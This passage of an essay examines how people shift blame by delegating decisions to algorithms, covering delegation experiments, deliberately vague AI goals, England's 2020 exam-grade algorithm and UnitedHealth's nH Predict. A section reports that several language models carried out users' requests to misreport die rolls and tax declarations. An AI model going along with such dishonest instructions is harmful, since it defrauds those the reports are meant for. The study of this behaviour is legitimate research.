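Kentucky's judges and the managers in the experiment received advice that someone else had arranged. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) let people choose whether to delegate. They asked 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany to imagine that they had to predict the performance of software engineers at a large company and could either do it themselves or let an equally accurate algorithm do it. The predictions would determine who got a promotion for some participants, and who lost their job for others.

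If people delegate to escape blame, they should delegate dismissals more often than promotions. The difference was slight, with 25.0% delegating dismissals and 20.6% delegating promotions (p = 0.37). Seeing the algorithm make mistakes in practice rounds had a larger effect, cutting delegation from 29.7% to 14.6%, although the participants' own predictions were no better.

Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that dislike of algorithms outweighs blame avoidance. They may be right, but their experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance. The engineers were imaginary and nobody could complain, so participants had little to avoid except their own discomfort. The results are also compatible with anything from roughly 5 points less delegation of dismissals to 14 points more. The participants were not personnel managers, who have to face the people they dismiss.

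In April 2026, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues were still collecting survey data from German and Swiss municipal officials for *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI* (2026), so the paper offers predictions but no results yet. In one experiment, officials choose between AI systems that trade public aims such as fairness against the officials' own protection from blame. Some of the systems are more efficient but eliminate jobs. Another experiment tests whether officials prefer to hand decisions to an AI when they expect serious consequences and public anger, because outsiders cannot easily see how the AI decides.

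Hemesath and colleagues also predict that self-interest will make officials avoid an AI system if it exposes them to liability. An official who chooses an unfamiliar system can be blamed for choosing it as well as for the harm it does. This official expects s in the inequality for delegation to be negative, and would keep the decision even if the algorithm were cheaper and more accurate. Kentucky's judges did not have this worry, since the legislature had made the choice for them.

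A score can also be used as evidence against an official who ignores it, as Surden argued. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Officials who expect to disagree often with an algorithm may therefore prefer not to have its advice on record. Because blame avoidance could help explain both why one office buys a system and why another refuses it, adoption alone is poor evidence of motive.

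### What would show motive

Experimenters could give officials the same recommendation but tell a random half that nobody else will ever learn of it. Secret advice is as informative and saves as much effort, but it is useless as an excuse. If officials followed it less often than advice on the record, the difference would measure fairly directly how much they wanted protection. Some of the recommendations would have to be lenient, because otherwise officials who only wanted to look tough could produce the same result.

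Court records allow a similar comparison without an experiment. Judges who are about to retire have less to fear from voters than colleagues who face an election, though both groups see similar defendants and the same scores. If the retiring judges follow lenient recommendations less closely than their colleagues do, saving effort is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers could also look at agencies that use one system for several kinds of decision. If agencies use it more for the decisions most likely to cause a scandal, and it is no cheaper or more accurate for those decisions, that would suggest they want protection. Researchers would also need to rule out workload as the explanation, because civil servants may hand unpleasant cases to an AI just to get through their work. König and Weissmueller, in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial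 Intelligence*, include efficiency gains in their experiment for this reason.

Documents written before anything went wrong could reveal a particular deployer's motive. A memo comparing two equally good options by who would have to defend them would be strong evidence of blame avoidance, as would a manager's request for a formula after deciding whose care to cut. Such records are rare, and most become public only through a court case, an inquiry or a leak, as with the internal government emails about Australia's home-care funding algorithm. Their absence proves little, because people who want to avoid blame have good reason not to put that motive in writing.

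## Die-roll experiments: why deployers leave goals vague

People who want to avoid blame may also have reason to leave an AI system's goals vague. Goal specification means writing down what a system should aim for and how it should trade one aim against another. A deployer can do this in detail or give a broad instruction, such as "put urgent cases first", and let the system work out the rest. A broad instruction saves time, but it may also let people get a result they would be ashamed to ask for.

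### Four ways to report a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. The research, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, included 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

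Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
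| A program with a broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the second study, 596 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and honesty rates among those who delegated were very similar.

A participant who wanted to cheat with explicit rules had to write down the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. A participant who turned the dial towards profit only expressed a wish for money. The program then changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to the total set by the dial, so the participant never had to name a false number. Köbis and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest or have others see them that way. A broad goal reduces this reluctance by making it easier to deny having asked for anything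 wrong.

At least for the training data, people who chose the dishonest examples probably knew what the program would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct.

The drop to 15% is less dramatic than it looks, because six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating, including the one right next to full accuracy. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals reported, which distinguish small exaggerations from large ones, and their main findings held. Full cheating also became more common with the training data and the dial, so small exaggerations don't explain the whole effect.

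The effect is more certain than the moral-cost explanation for it. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which left no room for denial, and the researchers had not expected this. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility also showed no clear pattern. Nobody in the experiment could punish cheating, so participants had at most their self-image and the researchers' opinion of them to protect. An official who also fears public blame has more to gain from deniability.

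Participants took advantage of a vague goal when they had one, but the chance to set one did not make them more likely to delegate. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate if they could use training data or a dial, but about half delegated whichever method was offered. Similarly, participants in the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues did not seem to exploit the leniency that an algorithm brought them.

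### Hints in plain language

People can give a language model instructions as precise as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for reporting their die rolls, one set for a person and one for a machine. *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

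Such hints were less common than the dial results might suggest. Only about 25% of the instructions were meant to ask for cheating, according to the people who wrote them, about the same share as with explicit rules. It may be easier to choose a setting labelled "maximize profit" than to write a hint. Outside raters saw dishonesty in 40% of the instructions, mainly because they found more requests for partial cheating. Either the raters were too suspicious or some writers did not admit what they had meant, which is easy to do when an instruction is vague.

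Machines were much more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat, though participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more. Köbis and colleagues gave the participants' instructions to four language models and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted a 6 reported for every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the people reported the rolls honestly, although this cost them money. The result was the same whether the instructions had been written for people or for machines.

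The fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, people followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

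A manager who hints at something improper may take less risk with a machine than with an employee, who may refuse and later testify about the hint. But Köbis and colleagues note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence. That gives a cautious manager a reason to make the instructions sound innocent.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three kinds of reminder: that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, that a false report is a form of dishonesty, or that the model must not misreport under any circumstances. They put these either in the system prompt, where a company normally sets up a model, or at the end of the user's message. The ban in the user's message worked best. With the die rolls, it was the only reminder that stopped GPT-4o, Claude and Llama from cheating in most cases, while the older GPT-4 responded well to all of them. But someone who wants to cheat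 is unlikely to add such a ban, and a company would have to write a separate one for every task.

These models all date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Köbis and colleagues' advice about people may stay relevant longer. They recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do, and always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. In both of the later studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves next time.

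### Innocent reasons for a vague goal

Most vague goals probably have nothing to do with blame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's goal to a contract with a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, and economists have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that gaps in AI systems' goals are likewise routine and largely unavoidable.

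Some gaps result from ignorance. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and did not foresee that it would collect them by going in circles without finishing the race. People leave other gaps to save time or money, when working out every case doesn't seem worth it. They may also expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a court fill the gap.

Leaving out an easily measured goal can even be wise. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. A deployer might leave a cost target out of a system's goal for the same reason.

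Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list strategic reasons. For instance, one party to a contract may keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal something that makes the deal less attractive to the other party. They doubt that such reasons apply as directly to AI, since designers do not bargain with their machines. But a deployer also has to deal with journalists, courts and the people its system affects, and it can keep information from them by leaving its goal vague.

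Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to decide which reports of damp get one of its 40 weekly inspections. The office's only instruction to the system is "urgent cases first", and it has not decided whether a child with asthma should come before an elderly tenant with a weak heart. If the office hasn't thought of the question, it should be willing to answer once a complaint raises it. If it was in a hurry, it should fill the gap when it has time. If its committee could not agree, the minutes will probably record an argument. Blame avoidance is more likely if the office has written precise rules about everything else, has seen who is losing out, and still refuses to answer when its own staff ask for a decision, though even then the managers may just be disorganised.

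The die-roll experiments rule out most of the innocent reasons for leaving goals vague. The task was simple, clear instructions took little effort, and each participant decided alone, so there was nobody to disagree with. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can use vagueness strategically, but they cannot show how often organisations do.

### When a vague goal pays

The housing office may have a reason to stay vague even if a written goal would work better. Let p again be the chance of a bad outcome, B the blame for it and s the share of the blame that shifts to someone or something else. The office can then expect to bear p·(1 − s)·B. With fictional numbers and B = 100, its options look like this:

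| Goal | p | s | Blame the office bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vague | 0.30 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Written down | 0.22 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| Left vague, but silence counts as the office's own choice | 0.30 | 0 | 30 |

Writing the goal down lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 30% to 22%, because staff and tenants can spot mistakes in a written rule before they hurt anyone. But it also gives critics a document to quote, as the education minister's written goal for England's 2020 exam grades did, so the office shifts less of the blame. The office's expected blame is 18 if it leaves the goal vague and 19.8 if it writes the goal down. An office that cares only about blame therefore leaves the goal vague, although this causes eight more bad outcomes in every 100 cases.

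If people treat whatever the office leaves open as the office's own decision, the office bears 30 for staying vague and will write the goal down. It will still write the goal down if staying vague shifts less than 34% of the blame, the point at which the two options are equal.

Being stricter only about written goals would make staying vague more attractive. If the office had to take all the blame for a goal it wrote down, it would bear 22 instead of 19.8, but it would still bear 18 for a vague goal.

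The same numbers help distinguish blame avoidance from haste. If vagueness shifted only 10% of the blame, as a written goal does, the office would bear 27 by staying vague. It would then write the goal down unless the staff time cost more than 7.2. When vagueness shifts 40% of the blame (s = 0.4), the office stays vague even if writing the goal takes no staff time.

A value of 0.4 might be realistic for a private user, judging from Carro and Lagnado's story about the hacked bank accounts. It may be much too high for public bodies, since Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that Dutch citizens showed no such leniency towards a public organisation. But managers who wrongly expect to shift 40% of the blame will still leave the goal vague.

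### Who fills the gap

The system has to rank the damp reports somehow, so if the office doesn't define "urgent", the definition will come from elsewhere. The vendor may have set a default threshold, such as counting any report that scores above 70 as urgent. If most of the vendor's customers are landlords who want to pay for fewer inspections, that threshold may be high. Such a number can matter a great deal, as the cut-off for recommending release did in Kentucky.

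A vendor can set a system's goal as well as its threshold. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software that RealPage marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024 over its pricing scheme. A landlord who used such software without setting limits did not need to tell it to price aggressively.

People may also choose a system for its record without giving it any goal. In an additional experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a person or a machine to report their die rolls after seeing each one's past reports. Participants preferred dishonest delegates, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An organisation could similarly buy the system that rejected the most claims elsewhere.

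Past data can also supply a goal that the deployer has left vague. If the housing office trains its system on earlier inspections, the system will learn whatever decided them, such as which tenants phoned most often. The office can then present the ranking as a continuation of normal practice, although it may never have decided to favour people who phone. The participants who chose training data in the die-roll experiment similarly chose a pattern of behaviour by pointing to examples. They saw only five of the ten reports in each set, because Köbis and colleagues wanted to imitate programmers who look at only part of their data.

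If the office uses a language model, the model's developer has a large influence on how the model fills the gap. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. There, OpenAI explained that it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

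According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users give instructions within both. The updated Model Spec also explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This could make hints more effective. If the housing office's managers keep complaining about the repair budget, a model that reads their messages might rank expensive repairs lower even though no one asked it to.

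In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one. He reports that users can override some principles only explicitly, while context can implicitly override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings and ask for clarification if it needs to, rather than privately decide what someone "really" wants. These rules are sensible for a conversation, but a system that ranks 3,000 damp reports overnight may have nobody to ask.

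Anthropic has published a similar document for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it is central to Claude's training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It includes guidance on weighing helpfulness to Anthropic, to the businesses that build on Claude and to its users. Anthropic may also add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, and Claude should normally put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness. So if a clinic leaves a medical question open, guidance that Anthropic wrote with many other users in mind may influence Claude's answer.

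Neither company could be expected to decide how a city should rank asthma against a weak heart. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The office therefore cannot find its ranking by reading the Model Spec, but it can give the model 200 old damp reports and see which ones it puts first. If the office then leaves its instruction unchanged, it has accepted the ranking. An office that never checks can truthfully say that it did not know, which is a good reason to treat whatever the office leaves open as the office's own decision.

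### Vague wording as a compromise

Probably the best defence of a vague goal is that people who disagree about values can often agree on its wording. Suppose half of the housing committee wants to put young children first and the other half the oldest tenants. If they have to settle this before the system can start, it may never start, and the reports of damp will pile up. If they agree on "urgent cases first" instead, they can act together.

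This can work well when people carry out the policy. Inspectors meet the difficult cases one at a time, tenants complain, and the committee may discover that its members disagree less about actual homes than about principles. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly argue that people can accept gaps in a contract because they expect a neutral process that they can understand and predict to fill them. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentioned, because everyone knows what others would think of a worker who smashed it.

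But there is no such common understanding of whether children or old people should come first, which is why the committee chose vague words. A scoring formula cannot leave the question open, because it needs a weight for each group before it can rank the first report. It then applies those weights to every report, so one half of the committee has lost the argument from the first day and may not know it. A language model can consider each report separately, more as an inspector would, but neither half of the committee agreed to let the model's developer settle their dispute.

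The committee could test its compromise by showing both halves the actual ranking. If both still support the system, they did not need the vague wording to work together. If one half withdraws, the agreement depended on keeping those members uninformed.

An imperfect ranking is sometimes better for tenants than no inspections at all, but that is a stronger reason to leave the goal vague temporarily than permanently. The committee could publish provisional weights and vote on them again after six months. Numbers can also make compromise easier. Members who will never agree on whether a child or an elderly tenant matters more may still agree to reserve 20 of the 40 weekly inspections for each group.

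## England's 2020 exam grades

A written goal should make it easier to see who made a value judgment. In 2020, England's education secretary set out his goal for that summer's exam grades in a signed letter, which the government published. An algorithm carried out that goal fairly closely, but when the results caused an outcry, the prime minister still blamed the algorithm.

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the exams on 18 March because of Covid-19. About 275,000 pupils had been due to take A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places, and about 950,000 to take GCSEs, the exams at 16. They still needed grades, and although their teachers knew their work best, teachers tend to be generous. Ofqual, the exam regulator, interviewed teachers for its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), and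 almost all of them had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. If teachers' A-level grades had stood, the share at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

Accepting the schools' grades would have protected pupils from losing a university place over an exam they never sat. It would also have disadvantaged the pupils of 2019 and 2021 when they competed with the 2020 pupils for places and jobs. Pupils at stricter schools would have lost out as well, because other schools graded more generously. Statisticians could estimate how far grades would rise, but deciding whether protecting pupils justified that rise required a value judgment.

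### What the minister asked for

In his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), sent to the head of Ofqual on 31 March, Williamson directed the regulator to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". He left the method of calculating grades to Ofqual and limited appeals mainly to whether a school's results used the right data and the process had been applied correctly.

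The same letter asked for grades based on schools' judgments of their pupils' ability, supplemented by other evidence. Ofqual could fully satisfy both this request and the direction on grade distribution only if teachers graded as strictly as examiners. In its reply of 15 April, Ofqual (2020) promised to give "due regard" to the direction, a weaker commitment than promising to follow it.

Ofqual later acknowledged that grades that were too low would harm pupils far more than grades that were too high, which was a reason to grade generously. It cited Williamson's direction first as a reason not to, followed by the credibility of the grades and fairness to other years. Ofqual also had a legal duty to maintain standards over time, so it might have favoured stricter grading even without his letter. In its public consultation, 54% of respondents agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers'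 grades.

### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

Ofqual's formula predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade in each subject, and then used the teachers' ranking to decide which pupils got them. For a large enough class, it worked like this:

1. Take the school's results in the subject over recent years. Call the share of pupils who got a given grade or better c.
2. Use national data to estimate what share of those past pupils would have been expected to reach that grade, given their GCSE results. Call this p. Make the same estimate for this year's pupils, and call it q.
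3. Adjust the past results for the difference between the two groups. The predicted share is c + r·(q − p), where r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either in past years or this year, whichever is lower.
4. Hand out the predicted grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils.
5. Place all pupils in the country on a common scale and move the grade boundaries so that the national results come out close to the national prediction.

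Suppose a school with weak results has 20 pupils taking A-level biology this year and had 60 over the previous three years. All of them have GCSE records, so r is 1.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this year's pupils (q) | Predicted share | Pupils, by formula | Pupils, by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 5% | 10% | 14% | 9% | 2 | 3 |
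| B | 20% | 28% | 34% | 26% | 5 | 7 |
| C | 50% | 56% | 62% | 56% | 11 | 13 |
| D | 80% | 83% | 87% | 84% | 17 | 18 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 19 | 20 |

Maya is the best biologist in the class, and her teachers gave her an A*. The formula predicts that 1% of the class will get an A*, which is 0.2 pupils and rounds down to zero, so Maya gets an A. Seven of her classmates also drop a grade, including the weakest, who goes from an E to a fail.

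Maya could hardly have avoided this. A class of 20 needs a predicted share of at least 2.5% before anyone gets an A*. In an example from Ofqual, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by earlier results got an A*, so one such pupil adds at most 1.8 percentage points to the prediction for a class of 20. If 10% of her school's past pupils had got an A*, the same adjustment would have given the class two A*s, and Maya would have got one of them. She is 19 marks short on Ofqual's scale of 100 marks to a grade, so the final national step could still give her an A*, but only if the boundary fell that far.

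In a normal year, the exam gives a pupil like Maya a chance to do better than anyone from her school has before. Ofqual considered giving credit to improving schools, but decided against it because few schools' results improve steadily enough to predict. The credit would not have helped an outstanding pupil much at a weak school that was not improving.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the numbers of 2020 entries and past entries, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone when this average was below 5, the formula alone when it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between.

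A class of 3 with 9 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 4.5, so the teachers decide the grades. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. Maya's class had a harmonic mean of 30, so her teachers influenced the results only through their ranking.

The limits of 5 and 15 were partly a value judgment. Ofqual estimated that they would raise the national share of A-level grades at A or above by 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for limits of 1 and 10, and 1.51 for limits of 10 and 20. It could have offset this increase by marking pupils in larger classes down further, but decided that this would be unfair to them. Their grades therefore did not fall as a result of the limits, but they lost ground to pupils in small classes who were competing for the same university places.

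The effect was large in some subjects. Of the schools and colleges offering Latin, 72.4% had classes small enough for teachers' grades to stand, but only 9.1% of those offering mathematics did. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

### Whose grades fell

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had proposed, nearly all of them by one grade, while 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher.

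Williamson's goal largely determined how many grades would fall, whatever formula Ofqual used to decide whose. The published national totals imply that the final calculated grades were on average 0.41 of a grade lower than the teachers' grades. Any other method with the same totals would also have taken away a net total of about 41 grades for every 100 entries. Matching the 2019 results exactly would have required larger cuts, because the share of calculated grades at A or above was still 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

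Ofqual could, for example, have lowered grades by the same proportion at every school. Maya might then have kept her A*, but schools that had inflated their grades most would have had an advantage. Ofqual instead relied on each school's record, which protected pupils whose teachers graded strictly but disadvantaged pupils who were much better than earlier pupils at their school.

The results also differed by type of school:

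| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

At grade A or above, private schools gained more than twice as many percentage points as comprehensives, but they started from a much higher level, so the proportional gains were similar, at 11% and 10%. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more. Colleges fared worse, gaining only 0.3 points at both levels. Class size probably explains much of this, because colleges tend to teach large groups and private schools small ones.

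Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against poorer pupils. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, accepted that the gaps between groups had not widened, but concluded that the public was angry in large part because people thought the process was unfair to poorer pupils. The averages could hardly have reassured someone in Maya's position, since the formula was meant to carry existing gaps forward unchanged and other people's results had lowered her grade.

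### Four days, then two departures

On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual and Williamson gave up the calculated grades. Pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). In her *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020), Ofqual's new head reported that A and A* grades at A level had risen by 13 percentage points overall. The government had abandoned the goal of keeping results in line with earlier years, rather than repairing a faulty calculation.

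Sally Collier resigned as head of Ofqual on 25 August. The London Economic reported that Williamson denied forcing her out and attributed the fiasco to the "unprecedented" situation. On 26 August, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". The Department for Education's top official, Jonathan Slater, also left his post, which BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs* (2020) described as fall-out from the exam problems.

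The algorithm had kept national results close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had asked, whereas Johnson's word "mutant" suggests a change nobody planned. Ofqual described even the unusually high grades in subjects with many small classes as a sign of the approach "operating as intended". Johnson may not have known the details, although the Cabinet Office had produced a paper called *Exam results 2020: what happened* two days before his visit.

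In FE News' *Boris Johnson and the ‘mutant algorithm’*, Kevin Courtney, a leader of the National Education Union, called it "brazen" of Johnson to shrug off a disaster his own government had created. Williamson's letter could support that charge.

### Who had chosen the goal

Ofqual could also defend itself, unlike the algorithm. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons education committee in September that Ofqual had first recommended holding exams with social distancing, and then delaying them, according to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*. Calculated grades were its third choice, and Taylor suggested that these should have been a kind of teacher's certificate instead of an imitation of exam grades. Williamson decided to go ahead with calculated grades. On 7 August, Ofqual also sent the prime minister's office a paper about the risks to groups including disadvantaged pupils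 and "outliers" like Maya.

Taylor had an obvious interest in this version of events, but the dates and the text of the direction support its main point. Ofqual was still responsible for choosing to rely on schools' past results and for releasing the full method only on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had too few outside experts review their methods and did little checking of individual results, relying on appeals to correct mistakes.

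The watchdog declined to judge how well any regulator had performed. It recorded that ministers in all four parts of the UK had directed their regulators to find a way of awarding grades without exams, and that the staff had acted with "honesty and integrity". All four systems lost public confidence and all four governments reissued grades based on what schools had submitted, so an unusual programming error in England is unlikely to explain the failure. The review also recommended clear roles for the person who commissions a model, typically a minister, and the people who build it, but it did not say that a minister had used the builders to avoid blame.

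Jon Coles, who ran United Learning, a large group of schools, wrote to Williamson about grading on 10 July 2020, a month before the results. In 2025, Coles told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. He recalled Williamson replying that he might be right but it was too late to do anything. Williamson testified that he did not remember saying this, and blamed "groupthink" across the UK about standardising grades, as Tes reported. Helen MacNamara, a former deputy cabinet secretary, said in written evidence that the department knew by July that grades would be unfair to pupils whose teaching the pandemic had disrupted, according to EdCentral. She "could not believe" that England had the same trouble a week after Scotland.

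If Coles remembers correctly, Williamson let the results go out knowing that the method might be badly unfair. That would make him more responsible for them, as with Stanford's officials and their vaccine list, but it would not show that he expected people to blame the algorithm. Time was short by July, and a minister mainly concerned with protecting himself had good reason to act on the warning.

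### How far ministers escaped

Two senior officials, Collier and Slater, lost their posts within a few weeks, while Williamson remained education secretary until September 2021. Ministers did well at keeping their jobs, but that is a poor substitute for polling on whom the public blamed. Collier or Slater may have left partly because of their own mistakes, and a prime minister can keep a minister whom voters blame.

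The delegation did not protect the policy. Ministers could point to an independent regulator, a public consultation and a technical report of several hundred pages, but they still had to reverse the policy within four days. Many people blamed the algorithm. The Government Actuary's Department's *A new model for modelling* (2021) quotes a BBC headline about dreams "ruined by an algorithm". But as the survey experiments found, people can blame an algorithm without excusing those who used it.

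Ofqual probably protected ministers more than the algorithm did, because the public could blame its head, who could resign. But Ofqual's chair could then tell parliament that the minister had made the choice, just as the managers of Denmark's railway had fought back against their minister. Williamson later did something similar to his own superiors. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) asked him about planning for school closures, not grades, he said that the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office had taken all the key decisions.

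### A plan or an excuse

Blame shifting is a motive for delegating only when the principal plans it, choosing a delegate so that there will be someone or something to blame later. A principal may instead delegate for other reasons, run into trouble, and then blame whoever or whatever is available.

The exam grades look much more like the second kind. Williamson signed a direction that set the goal, copied it to the chair of the Commons education committee, and let the government publish it within days as a *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020). A minister planning to blame the regulator would more likely have asked vaguely for "fair" grades and let Ofqual decide what that meant. There were also good reasons to involve Ofqual that had nothing to do with blame. It already regulated exams, and few people would have trusted grades that a minister had worked out himself.

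Some facts also fit a plan to avoid blame. Williamson left the method to Ofqual, restricted appeals, and apparently overrode Ofqual's preference for exams. But he could have done all this simply because he thought it was the quickest way to give more than a million pupils credible grades. Emails or notes from March 2020 about who would defend the results might change this assessment. The inquiry may also add evidence when it reports on children and young people.

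Improvised excuses are harder to prevent than planned ones. A rule that makes delegation less attractive to blame-avoiders does not affect a leader who delegates in good faith and later needs an excuse. Williamson's published letter did not stop Johnson from making an improvised excuse, though it gave Johnson's critics a quick answer. If a leader gets away with such an excuse, others may count on it when they next decide whether to delegate.

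Blaming the algorithm also affected the next year's decision. When Covid-19 led the government to cancel exams again in January 2021, Williamson announced that "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", as the Office for Statistics Regulation records. The government was again choosing between higher grades for one year's pupils and consistency with other years, but his words made it sound like a choice between people and machines. This time the government put the pupils first. That may well have been right, but anyone who blamed a mutant algorithm for the trouble in 2020 would not have known that the decision made grades less consistent with those of other years.

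## A US health insurer's prediction of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will stay in a nursing facility. The company maintains that the software has never refused anyone care, and that its doctors made every such decision. If so, any wrong refusals were the doctors' mistakes. Boris Johnson, by contrast, blamed an algorithm for grades that his own education secretary's policy had produced. People in charge can therefore shift blame to the employee who signs the decision, as well as to an agency or a formula.

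The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public health cover that Americans get from the age of 65. One of them was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then refused to pay for more, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the industry critic Wendell Potter (Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which runs nH Predict. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the care he received after the refusal, but denies that software made the decision.

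### How a forecast can become a limit

nH Predict compares each new patient with records of about six million earlier ones. The comparison uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, as Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, describes the plaintiffs' account. It estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and the risk that they will return to hospital. These are useful things to know. If a patient will probably leave in 18 days, someone can order a walking frame and arrange home care before then.

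But a forecast describes how long similar patients stayed, and any one patient may need more or less time. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 24 and 32 days. The average is 18, so a forecast of 18 days for each is right on average. If the insurer stops paying after day 18, four of the patients still lose a total of 24 days of care. Past stays are also an imperfect record of need, because some earlier patients may have left when their own insurers stopped paying.

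In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company describes how the forecast is connected to its decisions during a stay:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility.
2. For the review, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor, whom naviHealth calls a Medical Director.
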